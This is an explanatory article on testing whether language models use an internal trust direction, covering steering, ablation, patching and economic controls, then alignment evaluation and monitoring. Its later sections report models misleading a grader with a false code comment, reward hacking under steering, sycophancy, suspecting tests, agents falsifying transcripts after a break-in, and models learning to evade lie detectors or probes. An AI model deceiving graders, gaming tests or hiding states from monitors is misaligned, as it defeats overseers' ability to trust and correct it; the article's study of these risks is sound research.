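For clamping, the researchers can use values they measured on real records, such as records of 11 and 19 successes out of 20. If choices change only at values far outside this range, the result is weak evidence about how the model normally decides.

Ablation removes the information that the direction carries. Researchers often do this by setting *s* to zero, but zero may be an extreme value. If *s* varies between 8 for the worst partners and 12 for the best, zero would indicate far more distrust than even the worst partners produce. Setting *s* to its average of 10 for every partner removes the differences between partners while keeping *s* within its usual range.

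The important measure after ablation is how much more often the model delegates to reliable partners than to unreliable ones. Suppose the model normally delegates to 70 percent of reliable partners and 30 percent of unreliable ones. If ablation changes these figures to 55 and 45 percent, the model was using the direction to tell the partners apart. If they fall to 50 and 10 percent, ablation has made the model less willing to delegate in general, but a partner's reliability still affects its choices as much as before.

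Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decodability is Not Causality* why ablation is worth running even when a probe works. They studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and removed different groups of them. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily and that the model's answer was also sensitive to changed up to 27 percent of answers from true to false or the reverse. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed about 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

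The comparison is less surprising because the researchers selected the first group partly for its estimated effect on the answer, but it is still a useful warning for trust research. Removing the features that only the probe weighted heavily changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared features did, so a large change in a trust score need not mean a large change in behaviour.

If ablating the direction leaves the choice unchanged, that doesn't prove that the choice doesn't depend on trust, either. The model may store another copy of the partner's record, or later layers may retrieve it from the original text. Researchers should therefore also ablate the direction at every token from the partner's description onwards and in several layers at once.

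### Patching from one partner to another

Patching takes activations from one run of the model and puts them into another. Here, the researchers run the model on a reliable partner and an unreliable one, and then give the unreliable run the direction's value from the reliable run:

*h*(patched) = *h*(unreliable) + [*s*(reliable) − *s*(unreliable)]*v*.

The size of the change is realistic because both values come from ordinary prompts. But the resulting combination of activations may never occur naturally.

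*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a small network. In a version adapted to trust, the network has three activations. The first and third equal the partner's rating, and the second is always 0. The network sends a number of dollars equal to the third activation plus twice the second. For a partner rated 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the network sends 1 dollar. For a partner rated 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and it sends 3 dollars.

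Now suppose a researcher patches the good partner's value into the bad partner's run along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two runs is (2, 0, 2), so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) and produces (2, 1, 1). The network then sends 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 dollars, the same amount as for the good partner. But the first activation has no influence on the amount, and the second is always 0 in ordinary use. The patch changed the amount only because it converted the difference in the first activation into a change in the second.

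To detect this, researchers can remove the part of the direction that cannot influence the output and patch along what remains. In the example, only the second activation remains. It is 0 for both partners, so patching no longer changes the output. Liu and Chen note that researchers disagree about how often this problem arises in real models.

Another check is to copy all the activations at the same place and compare the effect with that of patching the single direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this because copying everything requires no training, so its effect comes from the network itself. They found that a single trained direction often has a larger effect than the full set of activations that contains it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one direction just before the output moved the model's answer about a movie review three times as far as replacing the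 whole review did.

This is possible because different parts of the activations can push the answer in opposite directions. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the remainder must have an effect of −2. Training that rewards the largest effect tends to find such a part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training to reward matching the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

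A larger effect from a trust direction than from the complete activations is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses trust. This matters especially for vectors trained to change replies, like those of Lasnier and colleagues. Computing a direction as the average difference in activations between texts doesn't select for a large effect, which is one reason to prefer this method for a causal test. Comparing a direction with the complete activations only checks the size of its effect, so a direction can pass this test and still represent something other than trust.

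### How much of the effect passes through the direction?

If a partner's record changes the model's choice by changing the direction's value, the direction is a mediator. To measure mediation, let *Y*(*r*, *m*) be the percentage of cases in which the model delegates when the partner has record *r* but the direction has the value it would normally have for record *m*. Write *H* for a reliable record and *L* for an unreliable one. The total effect of the record then splits into two parts:

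*Y*(*H*, *H*) − *Y*(*L*, *L*) = [*Y*(*L*, *H*) − *Y*(*L*, *L*)] + [*Y*(*H*, *H*) − *Y*(*L*, *H*)].

The first bracket is the indirect effect, which passes through the direction. The partner's record in the prompt stays bad, but patching sets the direction to its value for a good record. The second bracket is the direct effect, in which the record improves while the direction keeps the same value.

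Suppose again that the model delegates to 70 percent of reliable partners and 30 percent of unreliable ones, and that patching raises the rate for unreliable partners to 42 percent. The total effect of reliability is 40 points, and 12 of those pass through the direction, so the direction mediates 30 percent of the effect.

The researchers should also run the reverse patch, giving the reliable partner's run the value from the unreliable partner's run. If delegation falls from 70 to 58 percent, both patches give the same estimate of 12 percentage points. If it stays at 70 percent, a good record may be enough for the model to delegate at that rate, whatever the direction's value. The direction's effect would then depend on what else the model has read, and reporting it as a single percentage would be misleading.

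### Separating trust from generosity and risk

A direction could mediate the effect of a partner's record and still affect much more than trust. For example, the direction might make a model generous towards partners it rates favourably. One can test for this with the controls that economists developed for the trust game.

One control is a version of the game in which the partner cannot return anything. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, found that 13 of 32 people sent all $10 in the ordinary game, compared with 4 of 30 when repayment was impossible. People sent $2.34 more on average in the ordinary game, and the spread of the data implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about $0.40 to $4.30 for that difference. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with Americans recruited outside universities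 and again found that people sent less when repayment was impossible.

For a language model, the researchers would play both versions with and without steering. The part of the effect that generosity cannot explain is

(change in the ordinary game) − (change when repayment is impossible).

If steering adds $2 to the average transfer in both games, the difference is zero and the direction has probably made the model more generous. Cox reports a referee's objection that people may apply different fairness norms in the two games. The same could be true of models, which often respond strongly to wording. The two prompts should therefore be identical except for the sentence about whether the partner can return money.

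Steering could also make a model more willing to gamble. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a game designed to separate willingness to gamble from trust. A player can take a safe option that pays both players $10, or rely on a partner. A trustworthy partner gives each of them $15, while an untrustworthy one takes $22 and leaves the player $8. If the partner is trustworthy with probability *p*, relying on the partner pays the player an average of 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) dollars, which equals the safe $10 when *p* is about 29 percent.

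Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would take the chance. The average was 54 percent when a partner decided the outcome, 32 percent when a random draw decided it with the same payoffs for both people, and 37 percent when the draw affected only the player. The draw that also pays a second person is the best comparison for trust because it changes only who or what determines the outcome.

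A general questionnaire about risk would be a poor substitute. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which people's attitudes to risk explained their choices when a random device decided the outcome, but were not systematically related to their decisions to trust.

Averages can hide opposite reactions. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, 45 percent of people demanded better odds from a partner than from a random device, but 32 percent demanded worse odds, and the average difference was only 4 percentage points. Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect in individual cases, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how often this happens. A 25-point average rise in delegation could come from a 40-point rise in three quarters of scenarios and a 20-point fall in the rest. A developer who wanted to use the direction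 for control would need to know about such a split.

### An invented delegation experiment

In this invented example, a model can check a set of figures itself or delegate the job to a peer, another AI agent. In a matched version, a random device that returns a correct or an incorrect result replaces the peer. In both versions, the prompt shows that the peer or device got 12 of its last 20 jobs right, and the payoffs are the same. The researchers show a record instead of stating the odds because steering might work by changing the model's estimate of the odds, which it could hardly do if the prompt stated them.

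| | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates to the peer | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Relies on the random device | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Difference | 0 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Only 5 of the 25 points by which the direction raises trust in the peer are specific to relying on another agent. The other 20 also appear with the device, so they come from something that also applies to a lottery, such as a greater tendency to take risks or avoid the work. Researchers who tested only the peer would attribute all 25 points to trust.

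Detecting those 5 points takes far more data than detecting the original 25. With *n* independent choices in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the 5-point difference is

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40)/*n*] = √(0.9475/*n*).

With 200 choices per condition, the standard error is 6.9 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −8 to 18 points. About 3,000 choices per condition, or 12,000 in all, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. About 60 per condition would be enough to detect the 25-point effect on the peer.

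These figures assume that every choice is independent, but repeated answers to one prompt are not. Researchers who collect ten answers to each of 300 scenarios have 3,000 answers but only 300 scenarios to generalise from. They should use the same scenarios in all four conditions and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios. With an open model that answers in one word, they can read the probability of each answer directly, which removes sampling noise, but they still need many different scenarios.

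The example is simple to interpret partly because both unsteered rates are 40 percent. Bigelow and colleagues describe a steering vector as adding a fixed amount to the log odds of a behaviour, so the change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. Raising delegation from 40 to 65 percent adds about 1.02 to the log odds. The same addition would raise a rate of 90 percent to only about 96 percent.

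If the model had relied on the device 90 percent of the time without steering, an identical push would have raised reliance on the device by 6 points and on the peer by 25. The 19-point difference would look specific to trust even though the push was the same. The researchers should therefore adjust the payoffs until the unsteered rates are similar, or compare changes in log odds. They should also test several steering strengths, because in this account a small increase can cause a sudden change in behaviour.

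### Other explanations to rule out

The next table lists the controls and the alternative explanation that each one tests.

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| A game in which nothing can come back | The model has become more generous |
| A random device with the same record and payoffs | The model has become more willing to gamble |
| Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance of this size changes the choice |
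| Directions for altruism, risk-taking, refusal and agreeableness | The trust direction works through one of these traits |
| Neutral and swapped names for the actions | The direction favours a word, a letter or a position in a list |
| A direction learned again from new texts | The result depends on accidents of the original texts |
| Tests of fluency and general ability | Steering has damaged the model |

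Steering a model along random directions shows how much its choices change when the disturbance has no particular meaning. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lacks this control and acknowledges that its steering effects may not be specific to the moral concepts it studied. If researchers test 99 random directions, the trust direction has a 1 in 100 probability of having the largest effect by chance. The random directions should match the way activations normally vary, since a model may barely respond to an arbitrary direction.

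To compare the trust direction with directions for other traits, researchers need to use the same method, layers, tokens and strengths for all of them. Lasnier and colleagues' trust vectors were nearly at right angles to refusal, but the two could still have a shared effect, so researchers need to compare the pattern of choices each direction produces. An altruism direction should increase gifts that nobody can repay, and a risk direction should increase reliance on lotteries. An agreeableness direction should make the model more likely to delegate when the user recommends it and less likely when the user advises against it. A trust direction should mainly affect reliance on partners who might let the model down.

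A risk direction built from a model's choices is a better control than one built from word lists, because word lists may capture only talk of danger. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derived steering vectors for Gemma-2-9B both from the model's decisions about gambles and from lists of words about risk and safety.

Answer labels can produce a steering effect unrelated to the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions in which A meant that a behaviour was taboo, B that it was normal and C that it was expected. They then changed which letter stood for which meaning, but kept the same directions. On average across four models, steering still favoured the old letters by 3.0 to 4.1 units on a log-probability scale, while its effect on the intended meanings ranged from −1.0 to 2.2 units.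 If the directions had controlled only the meaning, the preference should have moved to the new letters.

A small part of each direction, making up 15 percent of its squared length, accounted for 96 percent of the preference for the old letters. Learning the directions from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, reduced that preference by 98 percent. The problem doesn't always arise; on another set of moral questions, steering mostly followed the meaning of the options.

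Gao and colleagues also found that published refusal vectors had a large effect on multiple-choice scores but did not increase refusal in open-ended replies. A test of delegation should therefore include tasks in which the model sends work to another agent, as well as two-option questions. Swapping the action names is especially important in games, where words such as "Cooperate" and "green" have had larger effects than the payoffs or moral concepts.

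Learning the direction again from new texts tests whether the method gives a stable result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could not recover their influential direction when they did this. If a second trust direction differs from the first but has the same effects on every task, the two may still be interchangeable. Neither supports a general claim about trust if their effects differ.

### Checking for damage and hidden pathways

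Steering can change a choice by disrupting the model. Researchers should check that the steered model still gives valid, fluent answers and does about as well on unrelated tasks as it does without steering. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, interpreted an effect only while the model kept answering "True" or "False". In a delegation task, researchers should also check that the steered model can still state the payoffs and the partner's record correctly.

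Changing activations at a control position can also help. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed activations at one token and at the token after it. Both changes were similar in size and stayed within the range of ordinary activations, but they had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, which general disruption would not easily explain.

An intervention that stays close to ordinary activations can still be misleading. In Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways, distance from ordinary activations did not reliably distinguish successful interventions that had worked through those pathways from those that had not. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", the AUC for distance to the nearest ordinary example was between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from chance, because the misleading interventions were often closer to ordinary activations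 than the others.

Liu and Chen's own test limits each unit later in the network to the range of values seen in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the intervention's effect remains. The test identified the misleading interventions well when individual units had unusual values (AUCs from 0.82 to 1.00), but much less well when every unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. A trust intervention that fails the test is suspect, but one that passes could still work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

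### Results that would refute the hypothesis

Before the experiment, researchers should write down which results would count against the hypothesis that one particular direction represents trust and that the model uses it when deciding whether to rely on a partner. Research on whether the hormone oxytocin increases trust in people shows why. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues describe a field with small samples, failed replications and hypotheses that researchers formed after seeing the results. They preregistered their own study, tested 359 men with little general trust in others and found that oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by about 15 percent.

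For the delegation experiment, the researchers might decide that a trust-specific effect matters only if it is at least 5 percentage points. They would then reject the hypothesis if the estimated difference between the peer and the random device were close to zero and its confidence interval excluded 5 points. An interval from −2 to 2 points would be clear evidence against the hypothesis, but getting one that narrow would take about 9,100 independent choices per condition. An interval from −8 to 18 points would leave the question open, even though it includes zero.

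Ablation and patching can also refute the hypothesis. Suppose the model clearly prefers reliable partners, but removing the direction at all relevant tokens and layers leaves that preference intact, and swapping the direction's values between partners has no effect. Suppose also that other interventions in the same places do change the choice, which shows that the method works. The model would then not be using this direction to decide whom to rely on, even if a probe could accurately read the partner's reliability from it. It might still represent trust in another direction, in a combination of several directions, or in a form that no single direction can capture.

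## What would a mismatch mean for alignment evaluation?

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose a probe indicates that a model distrusts another agent, but the model says it trusts the agent and approves its work. The model could be hiding its distrust. It is also possible that the probe is wrong, that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, or that training taught the model to speak well of everyone. Evaluators need further tests to tell which explanation is correct.

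### Six possible disagreements

If we classify the probe's reading, the model's stated trust and its choice as each showing either high or low trust, there are eight possible combinations. All three agree in two of these, and the table covers the other six.

The table includes three explanations for a mismatch besides faulty probes and information that the model doesn't use. A later computation may override the model's estimate of the partner, perhaps because the stakes are high or the user has told the model to cooperate. Training may have given the model a fixed manner of speaking. Finally, the model may be concealing its estimate, which means misstating it to mislead someone.

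| Probe | Stated trust | Relies on the partner | Rival explanations | Test to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | No | High stakes override the estimate, or the model doesn't use it | Lower the stakes and see whether the model now relies on good partners more than bad ones |
| Low | Low | Yes | Obedience overrides the estimate, or the model doesn't use it | Tell the model it is free to decline, then compare good and bad partners |
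| High | Low | No | Faulty probe, unused information, or an instruction to be sceptical | Change the partner's record and tone separately, and remove the instruction |
| Low | High | Yes | Faulty probe, unused information, or concealment in both words and actions | Change the record to check the probe, then patch the reading to see whether words and choices follow |
| High | Low | Yes | Trained disclaimers about trust, or concealment | Ask for a forecast of the partner's behaviour instead, and change who will read the answer |
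| Low | High | No | Trained politeness, or concealment | Change who will read the answer and whether the model gains if they believe it |

A trained speaking habit is the hardest explanation to distinguish from concealment, because in both cases what the model says differs from its internal estimate. The habit should appear regardless of who reads the answer, whereas concealment should depend on the audience and become more common when a false answer benefits the model. An evaluator could therefore ask the model to rate the same partner three times, telling it that the partner, the user or nobody will see the rating. A higher rating when the partner will see it might just be tact, so the evaluator should also vary what the model stands to gain.

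A model can become less open without being trained to conceal anything. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models that revealed less of their reasoning unprompted after being fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning rewritten in different styles. They remained easier to monitor on side tasks that required a lot of reasoning.

### Mismatch without deception, agreement without safety

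Calling a model deceptive implies that it represents the truth, communicates something else and does so to mislead. A mismatch is relevant to only part of this claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite an instruction to report results accurately.

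The researchers examined the model with a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short written explanation, and another turns the explanation back into an activation. They are trained to make the second activation match the original. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself and relied on that more than on the tool. The model was right to distrust the tool, but its report was still misleading.

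The evidence of deception is stronger in a case from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a line of code stating that it had not. The explanations described that line as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

Agreement between the three measurements can be just as misleading. Suppose an attacker emails an AI assistant and asks it to pay an invoice into a new account. The probe shows high trust, the assistant says it trusts the sender, and it makes the payment. The agreement shows that the model is consistent, but not that it trusts the right people.

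### Can models report their internal states?

Stated trust is useful to an evaluator only if models can report something about their own internals. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests this by adding a steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. The researchers tell the model that they may have injected a thought, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.

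Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 percent of the injections at one strength and never reported one that wasn't there. It detected the injection and named the right concept in 4.6 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, the model detected 63.8 percent of injections and also named the right concept in 24.1 percent of cases, but false reports rose to 7.3 percent.

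These figures make a "yes" from the original model far more informative than a "no". Every "yes" is correct, but if half of the trials contain an injection, a "no" is correct only about 53 percent of the time, because the model misses most injections. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would also suppress accurate reports. A model's statement that it has no feelings of trust towards anyone may be one of these learned denials.

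Training also seems to create the ability to detect injected thoughts. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training only on examples of good answers.

The experiment doesn't show that models can report how far they trust someone. Noticing an artificial disturbance like an injected vector may be easier for a model than reading its own ordinary estimate of trust. The researchers also found that detecting a disturbance and naming its content depend on largely separate mechanisms. A closer test would shift the model's activations along a trust direction, within their normal range, and check whether its stated trust changes accordingly.

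### Reasoning that comes after the answer

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to learn why it acted. But a model may settle on an answer before the text shows it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as they answered multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by asking another model to judge from the text alone.

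On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

The researchers measured the gap by comparing how the probe's and the text reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text and activations differed noticeably even on GPQA-Diamond's hard questions.

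Boppana and colleagues call the early-answer cases "performative" reasoning, but their results don't show any intent to mislead, as the word might suggest. The same gap would appear if a model wrote out steps it didn't need because it was trained to, or if it checked an answer before stating it. In a trust test, a model's long justification for relying on a partner may therefore have had little to do with its decision.

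Signs of hesitation are more informative. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed large shifts in belief.

The kind of probe also mattered. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, and the researchers succeeded only with a probe that learned which tokens to weigh most. Debnath and colleagues averaged over all of a story's tokens, and Yeo and colleagues read only the last token of a prompt. Either approach might miss a model's trust in a partner during a long stretch of reasoning, and an evaluator would then see a mismatch caused by the probe.

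### Influence that doesn't show in the text

Internal concepts can also change a production model's behaviour without visibly changing its tone. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories the model had written about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions to build a vector for that emotion. The paper does not claim that the model feels anything.

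They then gave the model pairs of activities and asked which it would prefer. Readings on the emotion vectors predicted its preferences, with a correlation of 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score, a rating used in chess, by 212 points on average. Under the standard Elo formula, if the model had been equally likely to choose either activity, that increase would make it choose the higher-rated one about 77 percent of the time. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose readings best predicted preferences also tended to change those preferences most when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85).

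No study has shown this combination of prediction and control for a trust direction. The vectors influenced the assistant's own answers even though they came from stories about characters. The trust vector of Debnath and colleagues also came from such stories, so a trust direction learned this way might have the same effect. However, the model only stated its preferences and never carried out the activities.

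The researchers also steered the model during coding tasks. Steering towards "desperate" made it more likely to reward hack, or pass the tests without properly doing the task. In one example, its shortcut checked only the first 10 numbers of a list that could contain 100,000, and its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also led to a shortcut, but the text included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. A monitor that checked for an agitated tone would have caught only the second case.

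Steering the model towards a "loving" emotion vector made it more sycophantic. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the steered model encouraged the belief, while the unsteered model politely questioned it. An evaluator might read the warmer answer as a sign that the model trusted the user more, although the researchers had not measured trust.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and don't track any one character's state over time. If trust works similarly, a low trust reading halfway through a conversation may concern an agent other than the one the evaluator is studying. Researchers should therefore take readings at the point where the model is deciding how to treat the partner.

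### How evaluators use internal evidence

Interest in internal evidence has grown as written reasoning has become less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic's test results show that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

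The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers expected, according to the abstract of the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

Developers now use activations at several stages. Anthropic's auditors used natural language autoencoders to look for problems before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, then checked their findings with other methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors agents used internally, first with activation probes, then with a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools,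 reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that it has built probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking.

Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful, as Lindsey notes, but they can't always find out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators could not query the main model, and they found that roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained parts that agents had falsified.

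A validated trust probe might have helped distinguish agents that believed what others posted on the message board from agents that joined in for other reasons. However, the internal checks that developers describe target problems such as reward hacking and awareness of being tested, and do not seem to cover trust.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that thinks it is being tested may cooperate without trusting its partner. If it believes the partner and the money are fictional, it has little to lose by relying on the partner. It might also cooperate because it expects a grader to approve.

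Suppose a model relies on a partner 90 percent of the time when it classifies a task as a likely test and 50 percent of the time otherwise. If it classifies 80 percent of evaluations but only 10 percent of real tasks as likely tests, it will rely on partners 82 percent of the time in evaluations and 54 percent in real use. A trust probe could correctly measure the model's estimate of its partners' trustworthiness in both settings and still not predict this difference.

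Models often suspect that they are being evaluated. AISI found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models don't always state this suspicion. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the autoencoder's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

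*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the explanations also suggested the model was aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged such awareness in only 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness also fell when they made test scenarios more realistic.

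The explanations can still be wrong, and they often include made-up details about the text the model has processed. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims are more reliable when they recur over several tokens. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with their automatic grader 97 percent of the time. This shows that the automatic grades closely match human grades, but not that the explanations correctly describe the model.

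In a trust test, a model's suspicion of the scenario could easily be mistaken for distrust of its partner. A model that thinks someone built a scenario to manipulate it may doubt everything in the scenario, which could lower a trust probe's reading even when the partner has a good record. Evaluators can check for this by comparing partners with good and bad records in scenarios that arouse about the same suspicion. If the probe reads low for both, it is probably responding to the scenario.

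Evaluators can also steer the model away from suspecting that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work with a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering of this kind was more effective than complex methods. But a steering vector that makes a model less suspicious of its situation may also make it less suspicious of its partner, so evaluators would need to measure the vector's effect on trust before using it in a trust test.

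### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the problem it is meant to detect is rare. For example, a probe might catch 90 percent of the cases in which a model conceals its distrust of a partner and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other cases. If 1 percent of 10,000 cases are real, the probe would correctly flag 90 cases and wrongly flag 495, so about 85 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

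| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real concealment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No concealment | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are correct, so an alarm alone does not prove concealment. The probe is still useful for deciding which cases to examine, because a flagged case is 15 times as likely to involve concealment as one picked at random.

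Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last few real cases. If the probe caught every real case but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, about 17 percent of alarms would be correct. If it caught 90 percent but wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent, about 65 percent would be correct.

A second check can achieve much the same. Suppose a reviewer examines the 585 alarms, with the same error rates as the probe but making errors independently of it. The reviewer would confirm 81 real cases and about 25 false ones, so about 77 percent of confirmed alarms would be correct. The two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 real cases instead of 10. In practice, the same misleading cue, such as unusually formal writing, might cause errors in both, and the second check would then add less.

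Reading a probe more often also causes more false alarms. If its errors were independent, a probe that wrongly flags 1 percent of tokens would flag about 40 percent of harmless 50-token passages at least once. Evaluators should therefore measure error rates for whole conversations or decisions, using cases like those expected in deployment.

### Should evaluators rely on internal checks?

The best argument for internal checks is that a model's words and actions can look fine while something is wrong. Steering towards "desperate" changed Claude's coding without changing its tone, and Opus 4.6 gave no written sign of suspecting a test. Henry adds that a model that behaves differently when watched can defeat a behavioural test but does not obviously defeat a reading of its activations. A probe can also detect a problem before the model acts. If an agent suddenly began to trust a web page containing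 hidden instructions, a monitor could pause it before it sent any money.

But evaluators can rely on an internal reading only as far as evidence connects it to behaviour, and for trust there is little such evidence. A probe that fails without anyone noticing could be worse than no probe if developers relaxed other safeguards because of it. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Lindsey says the tools for translating activations into text, some of which Anthropic already uses for monitoring, are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

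For now, a trust probe would be most useful for choosing which cases to investigate. Limiting what an agent can do protects against misplaced trust whether or not the probe works. For example, an agent that needs a person's approval to pay a new account can't lose money to a fake invoice just because it believed the sender.

### Training a model against its own monitor

Developers with a probe for an unwanted state may be tempted to penalise the model whenever the probe detects it. Training could then remove the state or change how the model represents it so that the probe can't detect it, and either change would reduce the penalty equally.

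Suppose a model has two activations, and the first represents how much it trusts a human supervisor. When this value is negative, the model distrusts the supervisor and ignores their corrections. A probe measures only the first activation. Before training, the activations are (−4, 0), so the probe detects distrust. The developers then train the model with a penalty on negative probe readings. This might move the trust value to the second activation, giving (0, −4), and adjust the later layers to use it there. The probe would then detect no distrust, but the model would still ignore corrections.

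In experiments that penalised models for setting off a lie detector, some models became more honest and others learned to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

Developers can weaken a monitor without penalising anything, by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that sets off the fewest alarms. This favours versions with problems that the probe misses. The same risk applies to written explanations of activations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding harmless-looking explanations would encourage models to satisfy the reader.

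As a safeguard, evaluators can learn a second probe from different texts and avoid using it to train the model or choose which version to release. If the first probe stops detecting distrust but the second still does, training has probably hidden the distrust from the first probe. Both probes could miss it if they read similar directions, so evaluators should also check whether the model now accepts the supervisor's corrections.
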